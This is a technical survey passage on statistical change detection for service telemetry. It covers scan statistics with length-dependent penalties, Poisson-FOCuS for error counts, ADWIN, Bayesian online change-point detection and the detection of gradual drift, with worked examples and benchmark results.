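The first scan statistics were used to judge clusters of events. Suppose a model service normally averages two independent errors every 10 seconds, and the operator slides a one-minute window along a day of records. The window should hold 12 errors on average, but the fullest minute holds 30. The chance of 30 or more errors in a minute chosen beforehand is about 9 in a million. But the operator picked this minute after looking at the whole day, which contains 1,440 separate minutes or, in steps of 10 seconds, 8,635 overlapping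 ones. The chance that at least one of them reaches 30 is between 1.3% and 7.7%. Joseph Naus and other statisticians developed formulas that narrow this range.

A fixed window has the drawback described earlier, because the operator rarely knows how long the cluster lasts. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, credits several statisticians, among them Martin Kulldorff in 1997, with the remedy of searching over the window length as well. Raw counts from windows of different lengths are not comparable, so Kulldorff's scan uses a likelihood ratio. If the stretch contains C events in total, and a window contains c of them where a constant rate would put e, the evidence for a cluster is

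c log(c/e) + (C − c) log((C − c)/(C − e))

when c is larger than e, and zero otherwise. The first term measures the excess inside the window, and the second measures the shortfall outside it.

Kulldorff applied the scan to disease clusters, where health officials want to detect ongoing outbreaks. His prospective version therefore considers only windows that end at the present, and officials repeat it as new cases arrive. FOCuS searches the same windows.

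### Episodes that have already ended

For Gaussian readings with a known baseline, the scan statistic is the largest moving sum (a window's total divided by √w, where w is its length) over all start and end points. It equals the highest value that the Page-CUSUM statistic reaches in the stretch, so a Page-CUSUM detector that ran the whole time would have reached the same peak when it happened. An operator who tests only windows ending now may miss it. For example, a shift of 2 that lasts 25 readings has an expected moving sum of 10 when it ends. After another 1,000 healthy readings, the window from the start of the shift to the present has an expected moving sum of only 1.6.

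Looking back also helps when the baseline is unknown, because the readings inside the window can be compared with all those outside it, both before and after. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) gives a version that does this. It computes the strength with the GLR test's formula, taking the w readings inside the window as one group and the remaining n − w readings of the stretch as the other.

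Suppose a shift of 0.2 begins after 400 healthy readings and lasts for 1,000. Its expected strength is only 3.4 when it ends, but rises to 6.0 after 8,600 more healthy readings. That is above the limit of 4.71, which pure noise exceeds in 10% of stretches of 10,000 readings when the baseline is known. The limit is nearly the same when the baseline is unknown. The scan can therefore find an early, temporary fault that was too faint to detect while it lasted.

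Adding up the readings works best if the fault moves them all in one direction. A faulty machine might alternately run fast and slow, which hardly changes the sum. Cai and Yuan (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Detection of Very Short Signal Segments*, show that a scan can still find such an episode by adding up squared readings. For an episode of w readings among n, with w greater than about log n, the smallest detectable amplitude is proportional to (log n / w)^(1/4), compared with (log n / w)^(1/2) when the shape is known. For an episode of 1,000 readings among 100,000, these expressions equal 0.33 and 0.11. The theory doesn't give the constants, so the ratio of three is only a rough guide to how much larger the amplitude must be when the shape is unknown.

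### Why short windows dominate

A stretch of telemetry contains far more separate short windows than long ones, so noise has more chances to produce a large value in a short window. The largest of N independent Gaussian strengths is roughly √(2 log N). Overlapping windows raise this maximum only a little because they share most of their readings. In 100,000 readings there are about 10,000 separate windows of length 10, and their typical maximum under pure noise is near 4.3. There are only 10 separate windows of length 10,000, and their typical maximum is near 2.1.

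An uncorrected scan applies one limit to windows of every length. Walther and Perry give a limit of 5.21 for a 10% risk of a false alarm in 100,000 readings, and the short windows determine this number. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (Wu and Siegmund, 2022) gives an approximation that puts the limit at about 3.1 if the operator tests only windows of length 10,000. At that length, a shift must be about 0.052 to reach the uncorrected scan's limit, compared with 0.031 to reach the lower limit.

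The same imbalance affects a detector that tests all windows ending now against a constant alarm level. Another of Wu and Siegmund's formulas implies that, at a level of 5, windows of up to 25 readings cause about two-thirds of the false alarms, and windows of more than 625 readings cause about 2%. An operator who mainly wants to find slow faults therefore has to deal with false alarms from short windows that cannot detect them.

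### A penalty that depends on length

Lutz Dümbgen and Vladimir Spokoiny proposed a correction in 2001, in work on estimating functions. It subtracts from each window's strength roughly what noise alone would produce at that length:

strength − √(2 log(en/w)), where e is 2.718.

The scan compares the largest corrected value with a single limit, which the operator finds by simulation. Long windows have a smaller penalty, so they can raise an alarm at a lower uncorrected value.

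*Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) proves that, in a very long stretch, the uncorrected scan reliably finds a fault only if its strength exceeds √(2 log n), whatever the fault's length. With the penalty, √(2 log(n/w)) is enough, and no test can do better, even if it knows the length in advance. For a fault of w = 1,000 readings in a stretch of n = 1,000,000, the thresholds are 5.3 without the penalty and 3.7 with it. In the paper's simulations with faults of random length, the scan needed almost twice the fault strength without the penalty as with it.

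These theorems describe the limit as n grows, and they hide a cost at ordinary sample sizes. Walther and Perry found that with 1,000 readings, the penalty raises the limit for a single extreme reading from 4.14 to 5.09. They recommend a slightly different penalty, simplified from one by James Sharpnack and Ery Arias-Castro:

√(2 log[(en/w)(1 + log w)²]).

The extra factor increases the penalty for long windows, so the limit for short ones can come down again. The table shows how strong a fault must be to have an 80% chance of detection at a 10% risk of a false alarm, based on Walther and Perry's simulations of 10,000 readings.

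| Length of the fault | No penalty | Dümbgen–Spokoiny penalty | Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 readings | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 readings | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 readings | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

For the fault lasting 1,000 readings, the smallest detectable shift falls from 0.17 without a penalty to 0.14 with the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty and 0.12 with the Dümbgen–Spokoiny penalty. This gain is useful but much smaller than expected from the theorems. Walther and Perry prefer the milder penalty because short signals matter most in the applications they have in mind. Someone looking for slow faults in telemetry could reasonably choose the stronger one, since a simple rule on single readings can detect short spikes.

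Both penalties assume that strengths have Gaussian tails. The blocked scan is more general and requires only a way to generate healthy data. It groups windows whose lengths differ by less than a factor of two and simulates a separate limit for each group. In the same tests, it performed about as well as the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty.

### Making the search affordable

A stretch of 100,000 readings contains five billion windows. Most of them are nearly redundant, because moving the ends of a long window by a few readings hardly changes its strength. Walther and Perry therefore test long windows only at widely spaced end points. For lengths from m up to 2m, where m is a power of two, the start and end must be multiples of

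m / √(2 log(en/m)), rounded up.

For windows of 1,024 to 2,047 readings, the grid points are 307 readings apart. This reduces the number of windows in that range from about 100 million to 963, and every possible start or end point is still within 154 readings of a grid point. For windows of up to seven readings, the spacing is 1, so the scan tests all of them. The total number of windows tested is roughly proportional to n.

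With so few windows, the operator can set the limits without simulation. The *Bonferroni scan* divides the permitted risk among the windows, so that the individual risks add up to no more than the total. It first divides the risk among groups of similar length, giving the Bth group, counted from the shortest, a share proportional to 1/B. Within each group, all windows share the risk equally. For 100,000 readings and a total risk of 10%, there are 11 groups, and windows of 1,024 to 2,047 readings are in the eighth. Each of these windows may have a false-alarm probability of

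0.10 / (963 × 8 × 3.02) = 4.3 in a million,

where 3.02 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11. In Gaussian noise, this corresponds to a limit of 4.45. The same calculation gives about 5.4 for windows of up to 15 readings and 4.0 for the longest group. The uncorrected scan would use 5.21 for all of them.

Simulation makes better use of the permitted risk than the Bonferroni calculation, which ignores the overlap between windows. In Walther and Perry's tests with 10,000 readings, the *Bonferroni scan* needed a strength of 5.7 to detect a fault of one reading, compared with 5.4 for the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro penalty. The two were equal for a fault of 1,000 readings. Approximation formulas for the maximum itself are less dependable. Sharpnack and Arias-Castro found that they often set the limit too high, and recommend simulation instead. Wu and Siegmund's formula, by contrast, underestimated the false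 alarms of a search over several lengths, though it was accurate for a moving average of fixed length. Since the grid makes each scan fast, simulating a few thousand healthy stretches is usually the safer choice.

### Poisson-FOCuS and error counts

Astronomers face a similar problem with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy light that last from a fraction of a second to minutes. To find a temporary excess of photons, they usually compare a satellite's counts with the background over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time units. The range of window lengths has mattered in practice. In its first four years, NASA's Fermi telescope detected 953 bursts, 135 of them on timescales that an earlier instrument had not tested, mostly ones longer than that instrument's longest window. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history and adapts FOCuS to search windows of every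 length that end at the current moment.

The algorithm assumes that healthy counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. If a window contains a events and the background predicts b, then its strength is

√(2(a log(a/b) − (a − b)))

when a exceeds b, and zero otherwise. The algorithm prunes its list of start times as FOCuS does, and it stores only the time, a and b for each survivor. A new reading adds its own count to every a and the predicted count to every b. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) describes a faster implementation that keeps a single running total instead of updating every start.

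The method applies directly to a stream of error counts. For example, we can set the alarm level at 5 for the earlier service with two expected errors per 10-second reading.

| Window | Expected errors | Errors needed for an alarm | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 13 | 550% |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 103 | 72% |
| 1 hour | 720 | 859 | 19% |
| 1 day | 17,280 | 17,942 | 3.8% |

A Gaussian approximation would set the limit for a single reading at 10 errors instead of 13. Healthy Poisson counts reach 10 about once in 21,500 readings, or every two and a half days, but reach 13 only about once in five million. The approximation is poor because small counts have a long upper tail. The likelihood-ratio strength accounts for the long tail, and Walther notes that the strength's own tails are close enough to Gaussian for the length penalties to remain valid.

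The predicted count can differ from one reading to the next, so an operator can raise it when traffic is heavy. But the prediction has to be very accurate over long windows. According to the table, a forecast about 4% too low for a whole day is enough to raise a false alarm. As in the FOCuS packages, the user can set a minimum size of change. For a maximum window of about an hour in this example, a formula from Ward and colleagues gives a minimum of 1.19 times the expected rate. The algorithm then drops any start point if the total count since then is no more than 9% above the prediction. This removes the false alarm, but the algorithm also misses any real fault that adds 4% for a day.

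The full search also takes less work than the grid. After a million readings, Poisson-FOCuS keeps about seven starts on average, while a grid of doubling lengths has about 20 windows. Ward and colleagues tested Poisson-FOCuS on eight days of Fermi data, chosen because a catalogue listed two reliable short bursts that the satellite's own software had missed. With an alarm level of 5 required in at least two of 12 detectors at once, it found all six bursts the satellite had found. It also flagged one event from the catalogue of missed bursts and one uncertain event that was in neither that catalogue nor the satellite's. The test limited windows to the latest four seconds, or 40 readings, so it doesn't show how well the method detects long, faint excesses.

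### Scanning across machines

A fault may affect one machine, every machine in a rack, or a whole cluster. If k machines have the same shift d and their noise is independent, pooling w readings from each gives a strength of d√(kw). With a shift of 0.2, eight machines reach a strength of 5 after about 78 readings each, while a single machine needs 625.

The scan can search over groups of machines as well as start and end times. If each group is a set of neighbouring machines, such as those in one rack, each window is a rectangle in a table of machines by time. Walther explains that these rectangles overlap so much that their highest score behaves like the maximum of about as many independent values as there are readings. Going from one stream of 100,000 readings to 100 such streams therefore raises the typical maximum only from about 4.8 to 5.7.

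Searching over every subset of machines takes little computation. For a given window, the best group of k machines is the k with the largest sums, so a detector monitoring 100 machines can sort them by sum and check 100 groups instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But choosing the largest sums also selects noise, which makes real anomalies harder to distinguish. Among 100 healthy machines, the best subset typically contains about 27 and has a strength of 6.4, even when the detector searches only one window. If faults tend to affect machines that share a rack or network switch, searching over only those groups is better.

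A simpler approach computes a statistic for each stream and combines the results by taking their maximum or their sum. The maximum is better for detecting a fault in one stream, while the sum is better when the fault affects many. Suppose one of 100 streams has a strength of 6 in some window and the others are healthy. The largest healthy value is usually below 3, so the maximum stands out. The sum of the squared strengths averages 100 in healthy data, with a standard deviation of 14, so the 36 added by the fault is hard to distinguish from noise. If all 100 streams instead have a strength of 1.5, the largest value is only about 4, which noise alone often reaches over a long stretch, but the sum rises by 225, or 16 standard deviations.

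Romano and colleagues tested a combination of both, computed from FOCuS statistics, on 100 simulated streams of Gaussian noise. They compared it with ocd, a method by Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth. ocd runs CUSUMs for a grid of shift sizes in every stream and combines them in three ways. Both methods had an ARL of 5,000, and the change came after 200 readings. The size of the change is the square root of the summed squares of the shifts in all affected streams, so a change of size 1 spread over all 100 streams is about 0.1 in each. The table gives average delays in readings for some of the 16 cases.

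| Streams affected | Size | ocd, known baseline | FOCuS, known baseline | ocd, estimated baseline | FOCuS, unknown baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 318 | 365 | 1,281 | 1,446 |
| 1 | 1 | 36.4 | 25.2 | 131 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 259 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 64.4 | 130 | 676 | 190 |
| 100 | 2 | 17.9 | 39.7 | 211 | 44.1 |

With a known baseline, ocd was faster than FOCuS in 12 of the 16 cases, by the widest margin when all streams changed. One reason is that ocd searches for a single start time shared by all streams, whereas the sum of FOCuS statistics uses a separate start time for each stream, which adds noise. FOCuS was faster for large changes in one or five streams, which Romano and colleagues attribute to the small maximum shift in ocd's grid.

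The result reversed when the baseline was unknown and ocd used an estimate from 500 training readings. FOCuS was faster in 14 cases, and ocd was faster only for the faintest changes in one or five streams. The typical error in the estimate is only 0.045 in each stream, but over 100 streams it amounts to a permanent change of size 0.45, comparable to the faults ocd is meant to find. Errors too small to matter in one stream can therefore make a detector that pools 100 streams less effective. More training data would reduce the error, so the comparison does not show that FOCuS is better in general.

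FOCuS can also run an exact search for a start time shared by several streams, but the computation grows steeply with the number of streams. Romano, Ward and colleagues put the work per reading at about (log n)^d for d streams after n readings. After a million readings, that is about 2,600 for three streams and 500,000 for five. A joint search is therefore practical for a few measurements from one machine, but not for a fleet. Their packages allow a different noise model for each stream, so the search can combine measurements such as latency and error count.

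## Methods that learn the window length from the data

Unlike the GLR test, which searches over windows without keeping one, two well-known methods keep a window that grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) decides after each reading whether to discard old ones. Bayesian online change-point detection assigns a probability to every possible window length. Both come from machine learning, where they were used mainly to keep a model's estimates current as its data changed, and this gives them weaknesses as fault detectors.

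### ADWIN

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that doesn't require programmers to guess how quickly a stream will change. After a new reading, ADWIN considers the ways to split its window into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages of the two parts. If they differ by more than a bound for any split, it drops the oldest readings and tests again, until every split is within the bound. The user can treat each cut as an alarm.

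For n = n₀ + n₁ readings that lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁).

The user chooses δ, and common software sets it to 0.002. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the same formula but calls m the harmonic mean of the two lengths. The correct value is half the harmonic mean, so a program that used the full mean would set the bound 29% too low.

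Suppose each reading is 1 if a request to a model service failed and 0 if it succeeded. The older part of the window has 40 failures in 800 requests, or 5%, and the newer part has 40 in 200, or 20%. Then m is 160, and the bound is √(ln(2,000,000)/320) = 0.213. The difference between the two rates is 0.15, which is below the bound, so ADWIN keeps the whole window even though the failure rate has quadrupled.

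The bound is so high because it must hold for any distribution between 0 and 1, including the most variable. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore also give a practical version that uses the variance σ² of the readings in the window:

ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ).

In the example, σ² is 0.0736 and L is 8.84, so the bound is 0.090 + 0.037 = 0.127. The difference of 0.15 exceeds this bound, so ADWIN starts to drop old requests.

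The second term reduces false alarms from short windows, but it makes the result depend on the units. Suppose 1,000 healthy training steps average 8.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, and the average then rises to 8.7 seconds. If the operator records step time in milliseconds, the expected difference passes the bound after about 5 slow steps. In seconds it takes about 34, and if the operator rescales a 20-second range to run from 0 to 1, it takes about 850. Detection is fastest in milliseconds only because the second term becomes negligible, so short windows also cause more false alarms.

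### What the guarantee covers

The first bound has two proven guarantees. If the mean is constant across the window, the chance that ADWIN cuts the window at a given reading is at most δ. If the means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN cuts the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires independent readings with a known range, but not Gaussian noise. Telemetry is often autocorrelated, meaning that each reading depends on the ones just before it, and the guarantees then no longer hold.

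Even with independent readings, the guarantee is weak for a stream that runs for months. A chance of 0.002 per reading allows a false cut every 500 readings, and adding up these chances proves an ARL of only about 250. The true ARL is usually much longer because this bound is cautious. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses a stricter confidence level that depends on the total length T of the stream. ADWIN then makes no false cuts in the whole stream with probability at least 1 − 2/T. For a stream of a million readings and two halves of 1,000, this raises the cut threshold from 0.12 to 0.29, so detecting a shift of a given size takes roughly five times as many readings.

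The practical version of ADWIN has no such proof. When both parts of the window are long, the second term of its threshold becomes negligible, and the test becomes a GLR test with an alarm level of about 4.3. In simulations for the FOCuS packages, limiting the risk of a false alarm to 1% over 100,000 readings required a level of 5.6. ADWIN tests fewer splits, but at 4.3 its risk over the same number of readings should still be much higher than 1%.

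### Compressed storage

An exact ADWIN would store every reading in the window and test every split. The efficient version, ADWIN2, groups readings into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the newest readings in the smallest buckets. Each bucket stores only a summary, such as the total and variance of its readings. When the number of buckets of one size exceeds a fixed limit, usually five, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest into one bucket of the next size. A window of a million readings needs at most about 90 buckets.

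ADWIN tests only the splits that fall between buckets, so it can locate a recent change to within a few readings but an old one only to within thousands. By default, common software also runs the test only at every 32nd reading, which can delay detection by up to 31 more readings.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) divides a stream of readings into runs. Within a run, all readings come independently from one distribution, and each new run draws a new level from a prior, a user-supplied distribution of plausible levels. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of readings since the last change. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu with independently deriving the same method in 2007.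 Engineers have since applied it to step times in model training.

The user also supplies λ, the expected number of readings between changes. In the simplest version, a run ends after any reading with probability 1/λ, however long it has lasted. Each new reading then leads to four steps:

1. **Predict.** For each possible run length, the algorithm computes how likely the new reading is, given only the earlier readings in that run.
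2. **Grow.** It multiplies the probability of each run length by this likelihood and by 1 − 1/λ. The result belongs to a run that is one reading longer.
3. **Reset.** It multiplies the same probabilities and likelihoods by 1/λ instead and adds up the results. The sum belongs to run length 0, which means that a new run begins with the next reading.
4. **Normalise.** It divides all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

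Three readings, 0.2, −0.4 and 5, are enough to show a change. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, the prior for a run's level be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and λ be 100.

| After reading | Value | Run length 0 | Run length 1 | Run length 2 | Run length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 99% | – | – |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% | – |
| 3 | 5 | 1% | 87.1% | 0.2% | 11.7% |

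Before the third reading, the run of two readings has a probability of 98.5%. It predicts a value near −0.1, so the likelihood of a 5 is only 0.000049. A new run has a probability of 1%, but it could have almost any level, so the likelihood of a 5 is higher, at 0.036. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.000048 for the old run and 0.00036 for the new one, which is now more than seven times as probable. After the grow and normalise steps, the probability that the latest change came just before the third reading is 87%.

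### From probabilities to an alarm

With a constant rate of changes, the reset step always moves exactly 1/λ of the total probability to run length 0, which is why that column contains 1% in every row. The probability of run length 0 therefore can't be used to trigger an alarm. Operators instead raise an alarm when the total probability of all short runs is high, or when the most probable run length suddenly drops.

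Adams and MacKay do not define an alarm or count false alarms. They show the run-length probabilities for measurements from a drilled well, Dow Jones returns and dates of mining disasters, and point out drops in run length that match known events or visible jumps in the data.

The 87% probability is correct on average over streams that change every 100 readings and whose levels follow the prior. The ARL describes a stream that never changes, where every alarm is false, so the probability does not determine it. The probability also depends heavily on the assumed rate of changes. With λ = 10,000, the same three readings would give a probability of only 7% that the latest change came just before the third.

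The operator has to calibrate the threshold to obtain a stated average run length (ARL). *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) derives an exact equation for the ARL of a threshold on a posterior probability but has to solve it by simulation. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) calibrates a similar threshold on 1,000 simulated healthy sequences of 200 readings each. Each simulation draws a new baseline sample, so the threshold allows for the error in estimating the baseline. The target was an average of one false-alarm episode per sequence, and the chosen threshold gave 0.992. At one reading every 10 seconds, that is a false alarm about every 33 minutes, which is far too often for a cluster.

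*Bagel* (2026), a faster Bayesian detector that merges posterior distributions, has a stricter false-alarm target. Its threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy streams of 2,000 readings, based on 500 simulations. If alarm times follow a geometric distribution, the average run length (ARL) is about 39,000 readings, or four and a half days.

### Comparison with the GLR test

The table compares the two methods with FOCuS, the fast GLR algorithm, when the baseline is unknown. The memory figures are for a million readings.

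| | FOCuS | ADWIN | Bayesian detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets | noise model, threshold | δ, units or range of the readings | noise model, prior for the level, λ, threshold |
| Memory | about 30 start times | up to about 90 buckets | up to a million run lengths |
| Work per reading | one test per start time | one test per split between buckets | one update per run length |
| After an alarm | the user restarts it | drops old readings and continues | continues |

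Adams and MacKay reduce the computation their method needs by discarding the longest run lengths when their combined probability is below a limit such as 0.0001. The average computation per reading is then on the order of the expected run length, though in the worst case it still grows with the length of the stream. Discarding run lengths saves the most computation when changes are frequent, but a healthy machine may produce hundreds of thousands of readings without a change.

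Computing time also affects calibration. The package *gridcp* (2026) sets the threshold of a CUSUM detector by simulating 20,000 healthy streams, each as long as the target ARL. For an ARL of one million, that is 20 billion readings. At the speed Romano and colleagues measured, FOCuS would process them in less than six hours. An operator could calibrate ADWIN or a Bayesian detector in the same way, but the Bayesian one would take far longer without heavy pruning.

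Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that if a detector restarts after an alarm, a guarantee on the probability of ever raising a false alarm covers only the period up to the restart. To limit the risk over the detector's whole life, the operator has to divide it among the periods between restarts, for example in proportion to 1/r² for the rth period. With a total risk of 5%, the first period gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each restart makes the detector less sensitive. ADWIN avoids this loss of sensitivity only because its guarantee applies to single readings and does not limit the lifetime risk.

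### Ramps and brief episodes

Both methods assume that a stream is level between changes, so they may split a ramp into many small steps. Suppose a stream drifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation per reading after a long healthy period. If the stream is scaled so that the second term of the practical bound is small, ADWIN raises its first alarm after about 400 readings of drift and then drops the healthy history. After that, it can keep about 650 readings of the ramp before the means of the two halves differ too much, and it raises an alarm and drops another bucket roughly every 100 readings. The difference in means at each of these alarms is about 0.3 standard deviations. After 10,000 readings the stream has moved by 10 standard deviations, but no single alarm shows this because the baseline has moved with the fault.

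This behaviour suits a program that needs the current mean. *Finite-time Analysis* proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of ADWIN's average is at most proportional to 1/√c after c readings following a jump. The paper also bounds the error under gradual drift. An operator looking for a slow fault should record the window's average at each alarm and compare it with a fixed healthy reference.

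A Bayesian detector with constant levels also divides this ramp into pieces of several hundred readings. A model in which each run has its own slope avoids this, but requires estimating one more number per run. *Bagel* is designed for linear models, which can include such slopes.

Brief episodes cause a different problem because they make ADWIN discard its long record of healthy readings. If a shift of 2 lasts 100 readings, ADWIN in suitable units detects it within about six readings and then drops older ones. By the end of the episode, the window contains almost only faulty readings. The return to normal then raises a second alarm, and if the fault soon comes back, ADWIN has only a short baseline to compare it with.

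Bayesian detection can recover from a very short episode because it keeps the older run lengths. If the three readings in the example were followed by a 0, the probability that all the readings belong to one run would rise from 12% to 86%, and an alarm after the third reading would have been a reaction to a single outlier. After a longer episode, the method finds two changes, and the third run starts again from the prior. The model cannot represent a return to the old level, so it does not connect repeated episodes of the same fault.

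### Measured false alarms and delays

Most tests of ADWIN use the errors of a classifier, a model that assigns each example in a stream to a category. Each reading is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. Concept drift is a change in the data. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten drift detectors at their default settings. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, they ran the detectors on the errors of three classifiers.

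| Classifier | Detector | Readings between false alarms | Average delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |

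At one reading every 10 seconds, ADWIN would raise a false alarm every 12 to 27 hours. CUSUM went 7 to 10 times as long between false alarms but took 1.6 to 5.5 times as long to detect a change. The detectors were not calibrated to the same false-alarm rate, so the comparison does not show which is better when the rates are equal. Some of ADWIN's false alarms may also have been responses to real improvements in the classifier, because ADWIN reacts to falls in the error rate as well as rises.

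The classifier can matter more than the detector. DDM, which signals when the error rate rises, averaged 238,456 readings between false alarms with one classifier and 1,408 with another. Iovine and colleagues used a simpler classifier of their own for the comparison across all 16 datasets. In that comparison, ADWIN ranked first for the share of changes found and was among the fastest detectors, but it was also among the most prone to false alarms.

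Oda tested ADWIN on streams of 20,000 readings, most with a change halfway. At the default settings it had a false-alarm rate of 18% per run, which suggests an ARL of very roughly 50,000 readings. It missed 60% of the changes in one family of streams, and its delays on the changes it found ranged from 56 to 5,320 readings. Oda then chose a setting that gave no false alarms on separate healthy streams, and ADWIN still missed 60%. These figures come from ten runs per family, in a paper that proposes a competing detector.

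In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and tuned each of 14 detectors on the datasets not used to test it. Depending on the type of change, ADWIN found 40% to 55% of abrupt changes but only 10% to 34% of gradual ones. In the gradual tests, 90% to 97% of its alarms were false. Each stream contained only one change, so a few false alarms per stream were enough to make this share high. SEED, which compares short-term with long-term statistics, did better, but 67% to 91% of its alarms in the gradual tests were false.

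Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled the datasets first to remove any changes already in them. Shuffling also removed autocorrelation and daily cycles, so the high share of false alarms arose under conditions close to those ADWIN's proof assumes. Telemetry in its original order would probably be harder.

None of these three benchmarks includes Bayesian online detection or uses telemetry from computer systems. As recently as 2024, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues wrote in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* that nobody had yet applied drift detectors to operational data. They proposed using one on server metrics such as processor load and network traffic, where an alarm would signal that an anomaly detector's training data no longer matched the stream and that engineers should retrain it.

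## Detecting gradual drift

The detectors described so far assume that a stream stays level between changes. Even so, a detector that tests every window length finds a gradually growing fault almost as soon as one designed for drift. A baseline that moves along with the fault is a more serious problem.

### How much evidence a ramp contains

Suppose the operator knows the baseline exactly, and the mean of the stream starts to rise by b standard deviations per reading. After t readings of drift, the mean is at bt. A constant shift of m contributes m²/2 of evidence per reading on average, so the ith reading of the ramp contributes (bi)²/2. The squares from 1 to t² add up to about t³/3, so the total is

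b²t³/6.

A detector that looks for a slope can collect all this evidence by fitting the best slope from each possible start time.

A step detector such as FOCuS fits a constant shift to the last w readings instead. On a ramp, those readings average b(t − w/2), so their evidence is

b²w(t − w/2)²/2.

A short window contains few readings, while a long one includes early readings that are still close to the baseline. The evidence is largest at w = 2t/3, where the readings average 2bt/3. It is then

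½ × (2t/3) × (2bt/3)² = 4b²t³/27.

The step detector collects 8/9 as much evidence as the slope detector. Because evidence grows with the cube of time, the step detector needs only (9/8)^(1/3) ≈ 1.04 times as long to reach the same threshold.

If the mean drifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation per reading and the threshold is 14, which corresponds to a strength of 5.3, the slope detector reaches the threshold after (6 × 14/0.001²)^(1/3) = 438 readings and the step detector after 455. At one reading every 10 seconds, the difference is less than three minutes. The table also includes detectors that use a single window or a single assumed shift. A CUSUM with an assumed shift m gains evidence only once the mean has passed m/2, so a large m delays it considerably.

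| Detector | Readings of drift before the alarm |
|---|---|
| Slope detector | 438 |
| Step detector, every window | 455 |
| CUSUM, assumed shift 0.2 | 474 |
| CUSUM, assumed shift 1 | 667 |
| Fixed window of 50 | 773 |
| CUSUM, assumed shift 2 | 1,118 |

Slower drift takes longer to find, but the detector finds it after a smaller shift in the mean. If b is ten times smaller, the slope detector's delay grows 4.6-fold, to about 2,030 readings. By then the mean has moved by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for the faster drift.

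The formulas for these delays use only the average evidence. A real detector takes the largest of hundreds of noisy values, which is usually higher than the formulas predict, so alarms tend to come sooner. The slope and step detectors may also need different thresholds for the same ARL, which could change a difference as small as 4%.

### Detectors designed for drift

The cubic formula also gives a theoretical lower limit on detection delay. *Detecting a Change in Regression* (Yakir, Krieger and Pollak, 1999) proves that for a large ARL, the worst-case expected delay cannot be much shorter than the time the evidence takes to reach log(ARL). For the same ramp and an ARL of one million, that time is 436 readings.

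They also prove that a CUSUM can approach this limit without knowing the shape of the drift, by using each reading as the estimate of the next one's mean. The proof applies as the ARL grows without limit, but the method detects slow drift poorly at ordinary ARLs. A single reading is so noisy an estimate that the average evidence per reading stays negative until the drift exceeds one standard deviation. The example ramp takes 1,000 readings to reach that point, and the accumulated evidence reaches log(1,000,000) on average only after about 1,160.

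Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, model a machine's gradual deterioration as a change in slope from zero to nonzero. They found almost no earlier work on detecting gradual change as data arrive.

Looking for a slope takes more computation than looking for a step. Page's recursion and FOCuS save work because, at a given shift size, a start time that has less evidence than another never overtakes it, but on a ramp it can. Suppose the slope b is 1 and the first three readings are 0, 1 and 5. After two readings, a ramp that starts at reading 2 has evidence of 0.5, and one that starts at reading 1 has −0.5. The third reading raises these totals to 8.5 and 10. The earlier start gains more because its predicted mean for that reading is 3, which is closer to 5 than the later start's predicted mean of 2.

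In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) give a similar example for exponential growth. They therefore limit the search to a window of recent start times and prove that the delay still approaches the theoretical limit if the window is longer than the expected delay. In their simulations of exponential growth, a window somewhat shorter than the delay made almost no difference. When the fault instead faded towards the baseline, short windows slowed detection considerably. They did not simulate a linear ramp, but seven-eighths of a ramp's evidence comes from its second half, so a short window should slow detection less than it does for a fading fault.

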